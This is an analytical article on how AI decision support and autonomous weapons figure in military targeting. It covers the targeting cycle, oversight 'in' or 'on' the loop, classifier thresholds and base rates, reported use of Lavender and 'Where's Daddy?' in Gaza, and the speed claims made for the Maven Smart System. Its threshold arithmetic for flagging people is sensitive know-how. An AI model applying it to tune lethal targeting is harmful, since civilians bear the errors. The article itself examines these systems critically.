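# The difference between AI-assisted and autonomous decisions in military targeting

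## From sensor data to attack: the steps and the people in them

Military targeting is the work of choosing people or objects to attack, attacking them, and assessing the results. Computers now help with most of it. Some software sorts drone footage for an analyst or proposes a target to an officer, who decides what to do about it. Some weapons, once a soldier has activated them, can find and strike a target without further instructions. People have very different jobs in these two arrangements, but international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs both. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions in attack.

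### The targeting cycle, with one truck

Armed forces call the sequence the targeting cycle, and each has its own version. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders set the aims, staffs find and list targets, a unit carries out the attack, and someone assesses the result.

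In a hypothetical case, an army is fighting along a river, and one evening its drone films a truck on a road behind the enemy's front.

Phase one happened before the truck appeared. The commander wanted the enemy's guns to run short of shells within a week, so the staff decided that vehicles carrying ammunition to them were worth attacking. It also wrote down limits, such as no strikes near the hospital. Software contributes little to this phase. A wargaming program might have shaped the commander's thinking, but Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI support for setting aims is probably still more hoped for than used.

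Phase two begins with hours of footage, nearly all of it showing an empty road. Software can pick out the frames that contain a vehicle, label the vehicle "truck", and link this sighting to earlier ones to make a track. The track might show that the truck has stopped three nights in a row at a building that analysts already list as a depot. The software can then score the truck against criteria that people have set and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. If the system then proposes the truck as a target, the proposal is called a nomination. Another program may suggest a munition and estimate the harm to people nearby.

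An analyst could do each of those things by hand, slowly. The staff also has to decide whether this truck is a lawful target, since the depot may hold flour, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The law reserves such judgments for people, according to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study by Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which added its own observations. A commander may consider the software's output, but no technical indicator can replace the judgment.

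The software's output can range from a label to a recommended attack. The ICRC contrasts a system that classifies a vehicle as an armored fighting vehicle with one that predicts, at 85% confidence, that it is a threatening enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. An officer who receives only the label still has to work out what the vehicle is doing there and whether it matters, while one who receives the recommendation starts from a conclusion already reached by another person or by software.

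By phase three the truck has moved, and the unit has to find it again. Software can follow it from one camera to the next, alert an operator when it reaches a certain bend in the road, and show which weapons are in range. A drone pilot checks that this is the same truck, looks for bystanders, gets approval and fires.

The unit could instead use an autonomous weapon, such as a munition that circles over the road for an hour. The soldiers load a target profile, set the area and time limit, judge whether civilians are likely to be there, and then launch it. They choose the kind of truck, the road and the hour, but the munition's sensors and software determine which particular truck it hits.

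In phase four, software can compare images from before and after the strike and estimate the damage. A person judges whether the truck is out of action, whether the strike hurt anyone else and whether to attack again. These judgments inform updates to the aims and the target list.

Real operations move back and forth between the phases, which sometimes overlap. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) divide the work into smaller steps: designating, identifying, analyzing, tracking, vetting and approving targets. They write that armed forces could use support software at every step. Force is used in phase three, but the decision to use it can begin in any of the first three phases. For example, an attack on the truck at 21:40 on Thursday may depend on a label that a program gave the truck on Monday.

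### Two kinds of system

A decision support system is software that filters, predicts or recommends and leaves the decision to act to a person. It doesn't have to use AI. Holland Michel gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and anybody can check the formula. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that armed forces have used such rule-based tools for decades, for instance to help air defense crews detect objects in the sky. Newer systems learn their rules from examples, which lets them handle messier problems but makes their answers harder to predict and explain.

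An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. AI is optional here too, and some writers count landmines, which have no software, as autonomous weapons.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish support systems from autonomous weapons partly by scope. Support systems can operate across the targeting cycle, though their current and near-term uses are concentrated in phases two, three and four. An autonomous weapon has a narrower role, identifying, selecting and engaging targets only in phase three, which is the phase in which people are killed.

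Their other distinction seems more useful for working out who did what. An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people made earlier and in general terms ("trucks of this kind, on this road"). A support system informs a decision that a person still has to make about one particular target. If the circling munition mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck, it attacks the farmer unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in support software harms the farmer only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

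Whether a system is AI-assisted or autonomous depends on how a unit has configured and connected it, and a single switch can change it from one to the other. The US Patriot air defense system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator has to order the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently of the operator. The hardware is identical in both. In some experimental programs, developers have connected support software to fire control so that it can automatically cue a weapon for the human user. Holland Michel also observes that the target recognition tools that now assist people could be used in an autonomous weapon.

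### What happens if the person does nothing

Because the hardware settles so little, people who argue about these systems often describe the human instead, as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. The loop is the repeating sequence of sensing, choosing and acting. People use these phrases loosely, but a simple way to make them precise is to ask what would happen to the truck if the operator fainted at the critical moment.

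With a human in the loop, the truck drives on. No attack happens unless a person approves it, so silence means no.

With a human on the loop, a supervisor watches the system and can stop an attack, but the munition strikes if the supervisor does nothing.

With a human out of the loop, the munition also strikes, and it would have done so without the fainting, because nobody could approve or stop that particular attack after activation. People still decided to launch the weapon and chose where and for how long it would search for targets.

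The Patriot missile system has a human in the loop in manual mode. In auto-fire mode, the human is on the loop as long as the crew can still call off an engagement. Nobody is in a position to stop a buried landmine from detonating.

A supervisor who has two seconds to notice that the truck is full of children and press a button to stop the attack is formally on the loop, but in practice very nearly out of it. The three terms also describe only the final step. An officer may be fully in the loop for the shot and have had no part in the sorting that put this truck on the screen and left forty others off it. The fainting test also does not measure how hard a conscious operator is thinking. The ICRC warns of the human as a "rubber stamp" who approves whatever the system puts forward, and having a human in the loop does not by itself prevent this.

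### Data to decisions

Armies want this software largely because they collect more data than their staff can look at. Data-to-decision throughput measures how many items pass from raw data to a human decision in a given time, and how many staff that takes. For the army on the river, it is the number of vehicles the intelligence section can take from footage to a yes or a no in one night, and the number of analysts it needs.

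The US Defense Department has been interested in automated data processing for command since at least the 1960s, according to E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions*. In the 1980s, its research agency DARPA set out to build AI systems that would help commanders make sense of a battle.

The phrase "data to decisions" comes from a later research program. In 2010 the Pentagon began a review of its research needs that involved more than 200 scientists, engineers and military operators, according to testimony by Zachary Lemnios, its research chief at the time. Officials cut 54 candidate topics to seven priorities, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates set out in a memo of April 19, 2011. Two months later, in *Process Used to Develop the DoD Science & Technology Priorities*, Baker (2011) wrote that one of them, Data-to-Decisions, aimed to "reduce the cycle time and manpower requirements"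 for analyzing and using large data sets.

Autonomy was a separate item among the seven, aimed at building systems that carry out complex tasks reliably and safely in all environments. The Department of Defense's *Data-to-Decisions (D2D)* page instead describes analysts overwhelmed by sensor data, and presents decision support systems as the way to shorten the time between gathering data and making an operational decision.

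The most concrete goals come from Carey Schwartz of the Office of Naval Research, who led the initiative. In *Data-to-Decisions S&T Priority Initiative*, Schwartz (2011) showed that sensor resolution and coverage were increasing while the number of skilled analysts stayed flat or fell. He wanted tools that would let one analyst manage 100 times as many tracks of moving objects, and 100 times as many objects, activities and events in imagery, with more than 98% classified correctly. His roadmaps for the following decade measured progress in tracks per hour and documents per day, which are measures of throughput, though he did not use that term.

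These were goals and may not have been reached. The tracking milestones start at 7 to 10 tracks an hour and rise to 1,000. An analyst who divided an hour equally among 1,000 tracks would have 3.6 seconds for each. That is too short for useful analysis, so "managing" a track must mean that software does most of the looking and the analyst sees what it flags. Even at the accuracy goal of 98%, an analyst who went from 10 objects an hour to 1,000 would be responsible for 20 wrong labels an hour, twice the number of objects the analyst used to handle.

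Schwartz did not want the analyst to become "a servant to the architecture", but he already assumed automation for problems where a decision may be due within seconds. He sorted national security problems by the time available and the volume of data into regimes he called automatic, assisted and discovery. Discovery meant slow searches through enormous stores of data.

Public statements soon stopped separating tools that help people decide from machines that act alone. In March 2012, the White House's *Obama Administration Unveils "Big Data" Initiative* announced about $250 million a year of defense spending under the heading "Data to Decisions". That heading covered both the 100-fold gain for analysts and "truly autonomous systems that can maneuver and make decisions on their own", so readers who meet the phrase today may need to check which technology the speaker means.

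The Department of Defense put $4.5 million into the Data-to-Decisions advanced technology program in fiscal 2012 and planned $13.8 million for 2013, then moved the money to another budget line and passed the program's goals to the armed services and agencies. The US military's Maven Smart System is a later attempt to meet much the same goals.

A hundredfold gain also means that software filters out a great deal before any person sees it. Suppose the software scores our truck above the threshold and ranks it first, and scores forty other vehicles too low to show. No officer decided to leave those forty alone. Holland Michel maintains that decision support systems do not "make" decisions, though he grants that they often influence them heavily. The essay in E-International Relations treats a decision as the output of a whole process, so changing one input changes the result, whoever gives the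 final approval. This leaves open whether sorting data and comparing it with human-set criteria is already a form of deciding.

The other question is how accountability for a mistaken attack changes depending on whether the human was in the loop, on it, or out of it. If the truck was carrying a family, the people who might have to answer for it include the officer who approved the strike, the commander who launched the munition an hour earlier, and whoever wrote the targeting criteria months before that.

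## How software sorts data and compares it with criteria people set

An hour of high-definition drone video, at 30 frames a second, contains 108,000 frames of about two million pixels each. The officer on the river gets one line of text: truck, grid square, third stop at the depot this week, score 0.87. Between the two, software reduces the raw data, compares the result with criteria, and either flags the item or leaves it off the list.

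### Data reduction

Often, separate programs label the truck, track it and match its stops to a known depot. Each program usually works only on the output of the previous one.

This makes omitted information hard to recover. If the developers defined classes for trucks, cars and tanks but none for people, the children sitting on the truck bed appear only in the video. No later program can take them into account, and the officer won't either unless somebody opens the footage. The software can also confuse two vehicles. If a truck drives under some trees and a similar truck comes out the other side, it may record them as one vehicle with one history.

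Armed forces and intelligence agencies reduce data about people in much the same way. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly collected phone metadata in Pakistan (records of calls and locations, not what callers said). Machine-learning software searched months of these records for patterns in travel, contacts and visits. It then gave each person a single score, high for suspected couriers of terrorist groups and low for civilians. The researchers add that Skynet was probably only one part of how the US identified targets.

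### Written rules and learned criteria

The simplest criterion is a written rule, such as "flag any vehicle longer than seven meters inside this rectangle after dark". Everyone involved can know what the rule is. A lawyer can read it before the operation and object that it will flag buses. An analyst can find out exactly why a truck is on the list, which is that it was 8.1 meters long and inside the rectangle after dark. But the rule is crude, and an enemy who learns of it can switch to shorter trucks.

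With a learned classifier, nobody writes the rule. Developers collect examples, perhaps 20,000 images, and people label each one "ammunition truck" or "other". A training program starts with arbitrary weights, scores the examples, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this many thousands of times. In one of the simplest classifiers the score is

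s = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are measured features such as length and speed, the w's are the learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With five features, a staff officer could print out the weights and argue about them. A modern image classifier can have millions of weights, and they apply to features that the training process built out of pixels, most of which correspond to nothing a person has a word for. There is still a criterion, because the same image normally gets the same score every time, but nobody can state it in full. People can only test it.

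People influence a trained classifier mostly through the examples they choose and label. If most of the pictures of ammunition trucks were taken on muddy roads, mud in a new picture may raise its score. If a labeler marked flour trucks as ammunition trucks because they parked at the same depot, the classifier will flag flour trucks, and it will look accurate when the developers test it against labels from the same person.

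| Step | What people fix | What the software fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Sensors, area, hours of collection | Usually nothing |
| Data reduction | Target classes, training labels | Learned features, and which details drop out |
| Comparison | The written rule, or the examples that replace it | The weights, and each item's score |
| Flag or no flag | The threshold | The order of the list, and which items stay out of view |

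The order of the list can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the staff sets the threshold at 0.60 and the software flags 200 vehicles in a night, but the analyst has time to review only 20. The analyst will probably review the 20 with the highest scores. If the twentieth vehicle scored 0.83, that score became the effective threshold for the night without anyone choosing it.

### Where to put the threshold

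The software flags an item when its score is at or above a threshold. The hard part is choosing the threshold, because lowering it to catch more real targets also produces more wrong flags.

A standard way to balance the two errors is to choose the threshold t that minimizes expected harm. Suppose the score is the true probability p that a person is a fighter. Let F be the harm of flagging someone who isn't a fighter, and M the harm of missing someone who is. Flagging then has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and not flagging has an expected harm of pM. Flagging does no more expected harm than not flagging when p is at least F / (F + M), so t is set to that value. If the two errors are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss, t is 0.9. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, t is 0.2, and the software will flag some people who are four times as likely to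 be civilians as fighters.

The formula needs a probability, and many scores aren't probabilities. A rating of 80 out of 100 may mean only that a person ranks above someone rated 79. To estimate the probability that a person rated 80 is a fighter, someone has to take a sample of people with that rating and establish from other evidence how many are fighters.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters, and the staff can choose between two thresholds.

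| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 1,800 (90% of 2,000) | 1,200 (60% of 2,000) |
| Others flagged | 4,900 (5% of 98,000) | 490 (0.5% of 98,000) |
| All flags | 6,700 | 1,690 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 71% |
| Fighters missed | 200 | 800 |

At the low threshold, the software correctly leaves 95 of every 100 non-fighters unflagged, yet almost three quarters of its flags are wrong. This is because the base rate, the share of fighters in the population, is low. There are 49 other adults for every fighter, so even a small error rate among the others produces many wrong flags. In a camp of 500 fighters and 500 other adults, the same software at the same threshold would flag 450 fighters and 25 others, and about 95% of its flags would be right.

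A single accuracy figure does not show this. In the town, the software classifies 94.9% of adults correctly at the low threshold and 98.7% at the high threshold. Software that flagged nobody would be correct for 98%.

The data can't determine which threshold to use. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 600 more fighters and wrongly flags 4,410 more people, or 7.35 for each extra fighter. A commander who prefers the low threshold is treating a missed fighter as more than seven times as bad as a wrong flag, even if no order includes that figure. This is a human decision about errors, though people dispute whether it also counts as a decision to attack. How bad a wrong flag is depends on what happens next. It wastes a day's work if an analyst investigates it for a day, but it may kill a family if an airstrike follows within the hour.

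### Lavender: the lecture and the book

The best-known reported case of software scoring a whole population is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in Gaza. Much of what the public has heard about its use comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. In 2026 Yuval Abraham, who reported the investigation, and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel. The film adds testimony, but it isn't an independent check on the article because the same reporter gathered that testimony.

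+972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI center of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that learned from lists of known militants and then rated other Palestinians by how closely they resembled those militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the army first used the system in Gaza in May 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The recorded and written evidence mostly concerns the system's design.

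A 2021 book that +972 attributes to the commander of Unit 8200 recommends a similar machine. It gives examples of features that could raise a person's rating, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. People would choose the features at first, and the software would later find others itself. The book doesn't mention Lavender by name. Both the book and the lecture predate the war that began on October 7, 2023, so they are good evidence of what the army wanted and could build, but not of how officers later used it.

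### Lavender: what the officers described

The officers' account fits that design. According to them, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A companion system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a netzpolitik.org interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak says Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning. In this method, developers label a small number of confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabeled, so the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It scores how closely each unlabeled person resembles the confirmed militants. Converting that score into a probability that the person is a militant requires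 a separate estimate of how many militants the population contains. Rehak and Woodcock relied on investigative journalism and on what is technically plausible, so their account can't corroborate the officers'.

One of +972's sources had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If he is right, some errors came from the training labels, and no choice of threshold could have removed them. A rescue worker whose calls resembled those of other rescue workers could get a high rating from software working as trained. The officers did report that the software wrongly flagged police and civil defense workers, as well as militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that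 had once belonged to one.

A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that on days when too few targets were above the usual rating, the army attacked targets with lower ratings, while superiors shouted for more. Four sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians. B. called this a peak and said that the total changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

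According to Rehak, the military lowered the threshold when it had hit its initial targets and still had jets ready. Under the formula that weighs unflagged targets against wrong flags, a lower threshold makes sense if the first error has become more harmful or the second less harmful. Idle aircraft might make a wasted bomb matter less to the military, but they don't reduce the harm to the person it hits.

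The reported error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, the sources said. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists, which had previously been an auxiliary tool.

If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. In a population of 2.3 million, that would be fewer than two wrong flags per thousand civilians, very few by the usual standards of classification. But the rate may not have held, because a sample drawn at one threshold is weak evidence about the people a lower threshold adds, who would normally include a larger share of mistakes. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership in its military wing, since Hamas governed Gaza and employed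 police and civil servants. The article treats the two as the same when it concludes that 10% of the targets were not in the military wing, so the true figure could be higher.

The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that an interviewee in the film *NAZA* gave different figures, putting Lavender's margin of error at 15% and saying it had identified 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to Hamas members. Some people have several phones and some phones have several users, so the phone count neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 37,000. The newspaper criticizes the film for leaving most speakers' roles unclear and for giving no date, place or second source for a strike that the interviewee blamed on Lavender.

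B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each suspected junior militant, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and that he reviewed dozens a day. At that pace, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch some errors, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks and that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. It could not catch the error B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, may have played a part, but the officers said the army had also told them they didn't need to look at the underlying intelligence.

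The sources disagree about how many civilian deaths the army allowed for each junior militant. One said up to 15, and another said 20. An officer called E. claimed that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but according to the others, the army was only just approving the automatic use of Lavender's lists around then.

### "Where's Daddy?"

Because a rating doesn't give a person's location, the sources said, officers entered people into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?". These programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered the house that the army's surveillance systems had linked to him. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The criterion, that a particular person has entered a particular building, is close to a written rule, so it is much easier to understand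 than Lavender's. Any mistake in the list of people carries over to this step.

According to the sources, the list at first held several thousand names, including members of Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7. One source said it later included everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Looking back, he thought this had been a serious decision for someone at his level.

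Using the two systems in sequence compounds their errors. If 90% of the people on a list are fighters, the tracker is right about who is at home 90% of the time (an invented figure), and the two errors are unrelated, then 81% of alerts lead to a fighter who is there. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) retells a case from *NAZA* of a strike on a home after the father had gone out and left his phone behind. The strike killed his two young daughters, according to the soldier who described it.

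WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), a review of the film, describes "Where's Daddy?" as using children's words to confirm that their fathers are home. The +972 article doesn't mention that method. The Times of Israel complains that the film never makes clear whether "Where's Daddy?" is a system or a protocol.

### The Israeli military's account

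The IDF rejects most of this. In a written response to the Guardian, it says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

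In its later reply to the film, reported in Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the IDF adds that AI has never independently selected targets and that operational commanders decide whether to strike. It argues that intelligence personnel usually know only the early stages of the process and speculate about the rest. According to GreatReporter, the filmmakers respond that they checked testimony against classified documents and that some of their sources took part in final authorizations. The IDF also told the Washington Post, in a statement that the NZ Herald republished, that such tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

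The denial about prediction is the hardest to accept as written, because Col. Yoav described on camera a system that rated Palestinians by their likeness to known militants. Perhaps he meant a different system, or the IDF means only that no rating is final. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts that Israel has compared Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet, but that doesn't rule out ratings, since a spreadsheet can also store them and sort people by them.

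The statements about independent review are harder to test because they describe what the directives require, while the officers were describing what they did on shift. Both could be accurate if officers widely ignored the requirement or their superiors waived it.

Both sides say the military used numerical thresholds for civilian deaths, but they disagree about whether officers weighed the harm when expected deaths fell below them. GreatReporter describes a separate investigation that examined dozens of military records and drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It traced the change in the permitted number of deaths to an order at 1 p.m. on October 7, which let mid-ranking officers authorize attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military says the thresholds determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer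 still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive. The figure of 20 therefore has better support than most of the Lavender testimony.

If the IDF has records of the threshold in force each day, how many people were above it, and how long each file stayed open before an officer approved it, releasing them could settle many of the remaining questions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary the British defense think tank published almost nine months into the war, cautioned that outsiders could not fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

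## How much faster targeting becomes: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. The data company Palantir builds it. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone footage with AI. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Officials talk about Maven's speed much more often than its accuracy.

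### One target, from feed to damage check

The fullest public walk-through of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and the work of Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. Suppose the army on the river had Maven, and its drone filmed the truck again.

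Maven puts the drone video on a single map with satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. He also says commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

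A computer-vision model then finds the truck in the video and draws a yellow box around it on the analyst's screen. This step saves more labor than any other in the sequence. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. With Maven, an analyst looks mainly at what the model has flagged.

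Next the analyst checks the label. CSIS calls this step quick and straightforward, which it probably is, because the analyst only has to decide whether the object in the yellow box is a truck. This check doesn't establish whether the truck is carrying shells or flour.

Once a user selects the truck as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. In the Iran war, the Guardian reported, the software also considered weapon stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets. It used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which relays the Guardian's report. A person is still responsible for judging whether the strike is legal.

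The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the drone's camera. This damage check shows whether the truck is burning but is much less likely to show what was in it.

Throughout this sequence Maven is a decision support system with a human in the loop.

### What language models add, and which ones

Maven used computer vision before it added large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that the language models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. They can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. For example, an analyst could ask which vehicles have stopped at the depot more than twice this week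 instead of scrolling through the tracks.

According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list one tool for analyzing uploaded documents, another that provides interactive assistants, and a third for building new functions without writing code. Officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report. These briefs reduce the data further. A vision model labels the video and a language model helps write a page about those labels, so the commander reads a summary two steps removed from the video.

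The Washington Post reported, and The Decoder relayed, that during the Iran war the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. This goes well beyond summarizing and counts as nomination in the targeting cycle.

The language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir brought to classified networks after the two companies announced a partnership in November 2024. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in February 2026, after a contract dispute over limits on military use. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace it, a source told Reuters in March (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, carried by CNA).

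Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven users had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using all Anthropic products. But several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and multiple sources said that it was embedded in Maven. Unlike many of the BBC's sources, Michael spoke on the record, but he had a reason to make the transition sound easy. Perhaps he and the BBC's sources were describing different parts of a very large system.

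Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. We can't tell from either remark which model makes fewer mistakes in identifying trucks. The public figures for how much language models speed up targeting date from when Maven ran on Claude, and may not hold for the models that replaced it.

### Where the speed figures come from

The best-known figure is that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study follows Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practices finding, choosing and striking targets. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Software developers watch them and then revise Maven in 90-day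 cycles.

Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as the most efficient in US history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff in 2003. In the later *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) date the result to 2022 and mention that the first experiment, in August 2020, had not gone especially well.

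Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. They studied how the army got the software built and deliberately left out most operational detail. They don't define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes from detection to strike, or something else, and they give no error rate for either cell. They also compare a cell fighting a war in 2003 with a corps firing at practice targets. I think the study is good evidence that Maven saves a lot of staff time, but weak evidence for the exact ratio. The ratio happens to match Schwartz's hundredfold goal, although he was counting tracks and objects in images.

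Computer vision took US forces from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and language models raised that to 5,000, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, which summarizes an extract from Manson's book. The numbers come from officials at the NGA, which helped run Maven. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold gain from language models to a single anonymous NGA official, and no published test supports it.

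It is also unclear whether the 5,000 targets were to be struck or only processed. Hvylya writes of forces "hitting" targets, while GZERO Media (2026), reporting on an interview with Manson, writes of targets that the system could "process". Processing is much more plausible, because at 5,000 strikes a day the US would have hit its first 38 days of targets in Iran in less than three days.

Some accounts instead give a figure of 1,000 an hour. It probably comes from a sentence in Probasco saying that army leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. That goal counts decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, so it isn't comparable to the figure of 1,000 a day, which is an official's estimate of what Maven could do before it had language models.

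The US campaign in Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. It provides target counts from actual combat, though these are the attacker's own tallies. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites CENTCOM's figure of 1,000 targets struck on the first day, and CSIS gives more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

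The first day, with a thousand targets, was unusual. The campaign averaged 342 targets a day overall (13,000 in 38 days), but about 324 a day after the first. This is consistent with a separate estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the campaign settled into 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026). That pace was well below the 5,000 targets a day that officials claim for the software. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets also limit how many strikes a military can carry out.

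It is hard to say how much Maven contributed to the first day's strikes. CSIS calls them a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the NPR program *Fresh Air*, in a transcript copied by Stealth Edit Watch, described the opening strikes as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq. If both descriptions refer to targets per day, the US managed more than 500 a day in 2003 without Maven, so the increase can't be tenfold. CSIS may have meant what a staff of the same size could do, which would fit the Scarlet Dragon result better.

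Manson is more careful, saying in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the thousand targets don't "have to be because of AI". CENTCOM told her that it was using several AI tools and that these cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. It didn't name Maven, which she identified through other reporting. Harper reports that by September Stanley was openly crediting Maven with helping the military strike the 13,000 targets.

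### How long that leaves for each target

If one officer worked around the clock and approved every target, the average time for each would be 86,400 seconds (one day) divided by the number of targets that day. With 20 reviewers always on duty, each taking separate targets, the average would be 20 times as long.

| Rate | Targets a day | One officer | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days in Iran | 342 | 4 min 13 s | 84 min |
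| First day in Iran | 1,000 | 86 s | 29 min |
| Capacity with language models, according to NGA officials | 5,000 | 17 s | 5 min 46 s |
| Army's hope of 1,000 decisions an hour | 24,000 | 3.6 s | 72 s |

The factor of 20 between the times in the last two columns is an assumption, because the number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public. Each target on the first day could have had well over two hours of review if there were 100 reviewers, or less than two minutes if there was only one.

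The process may have taken longer than the table suggests, because much of the work can happen before a war. Planners can examine an air base for years, estimate the risk to people nearby and choose a weapon, so that on the day of the strike an officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed. That confirmation matters because files go out of date. The targets US forces struck on the first day included a school in a former military building, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor.

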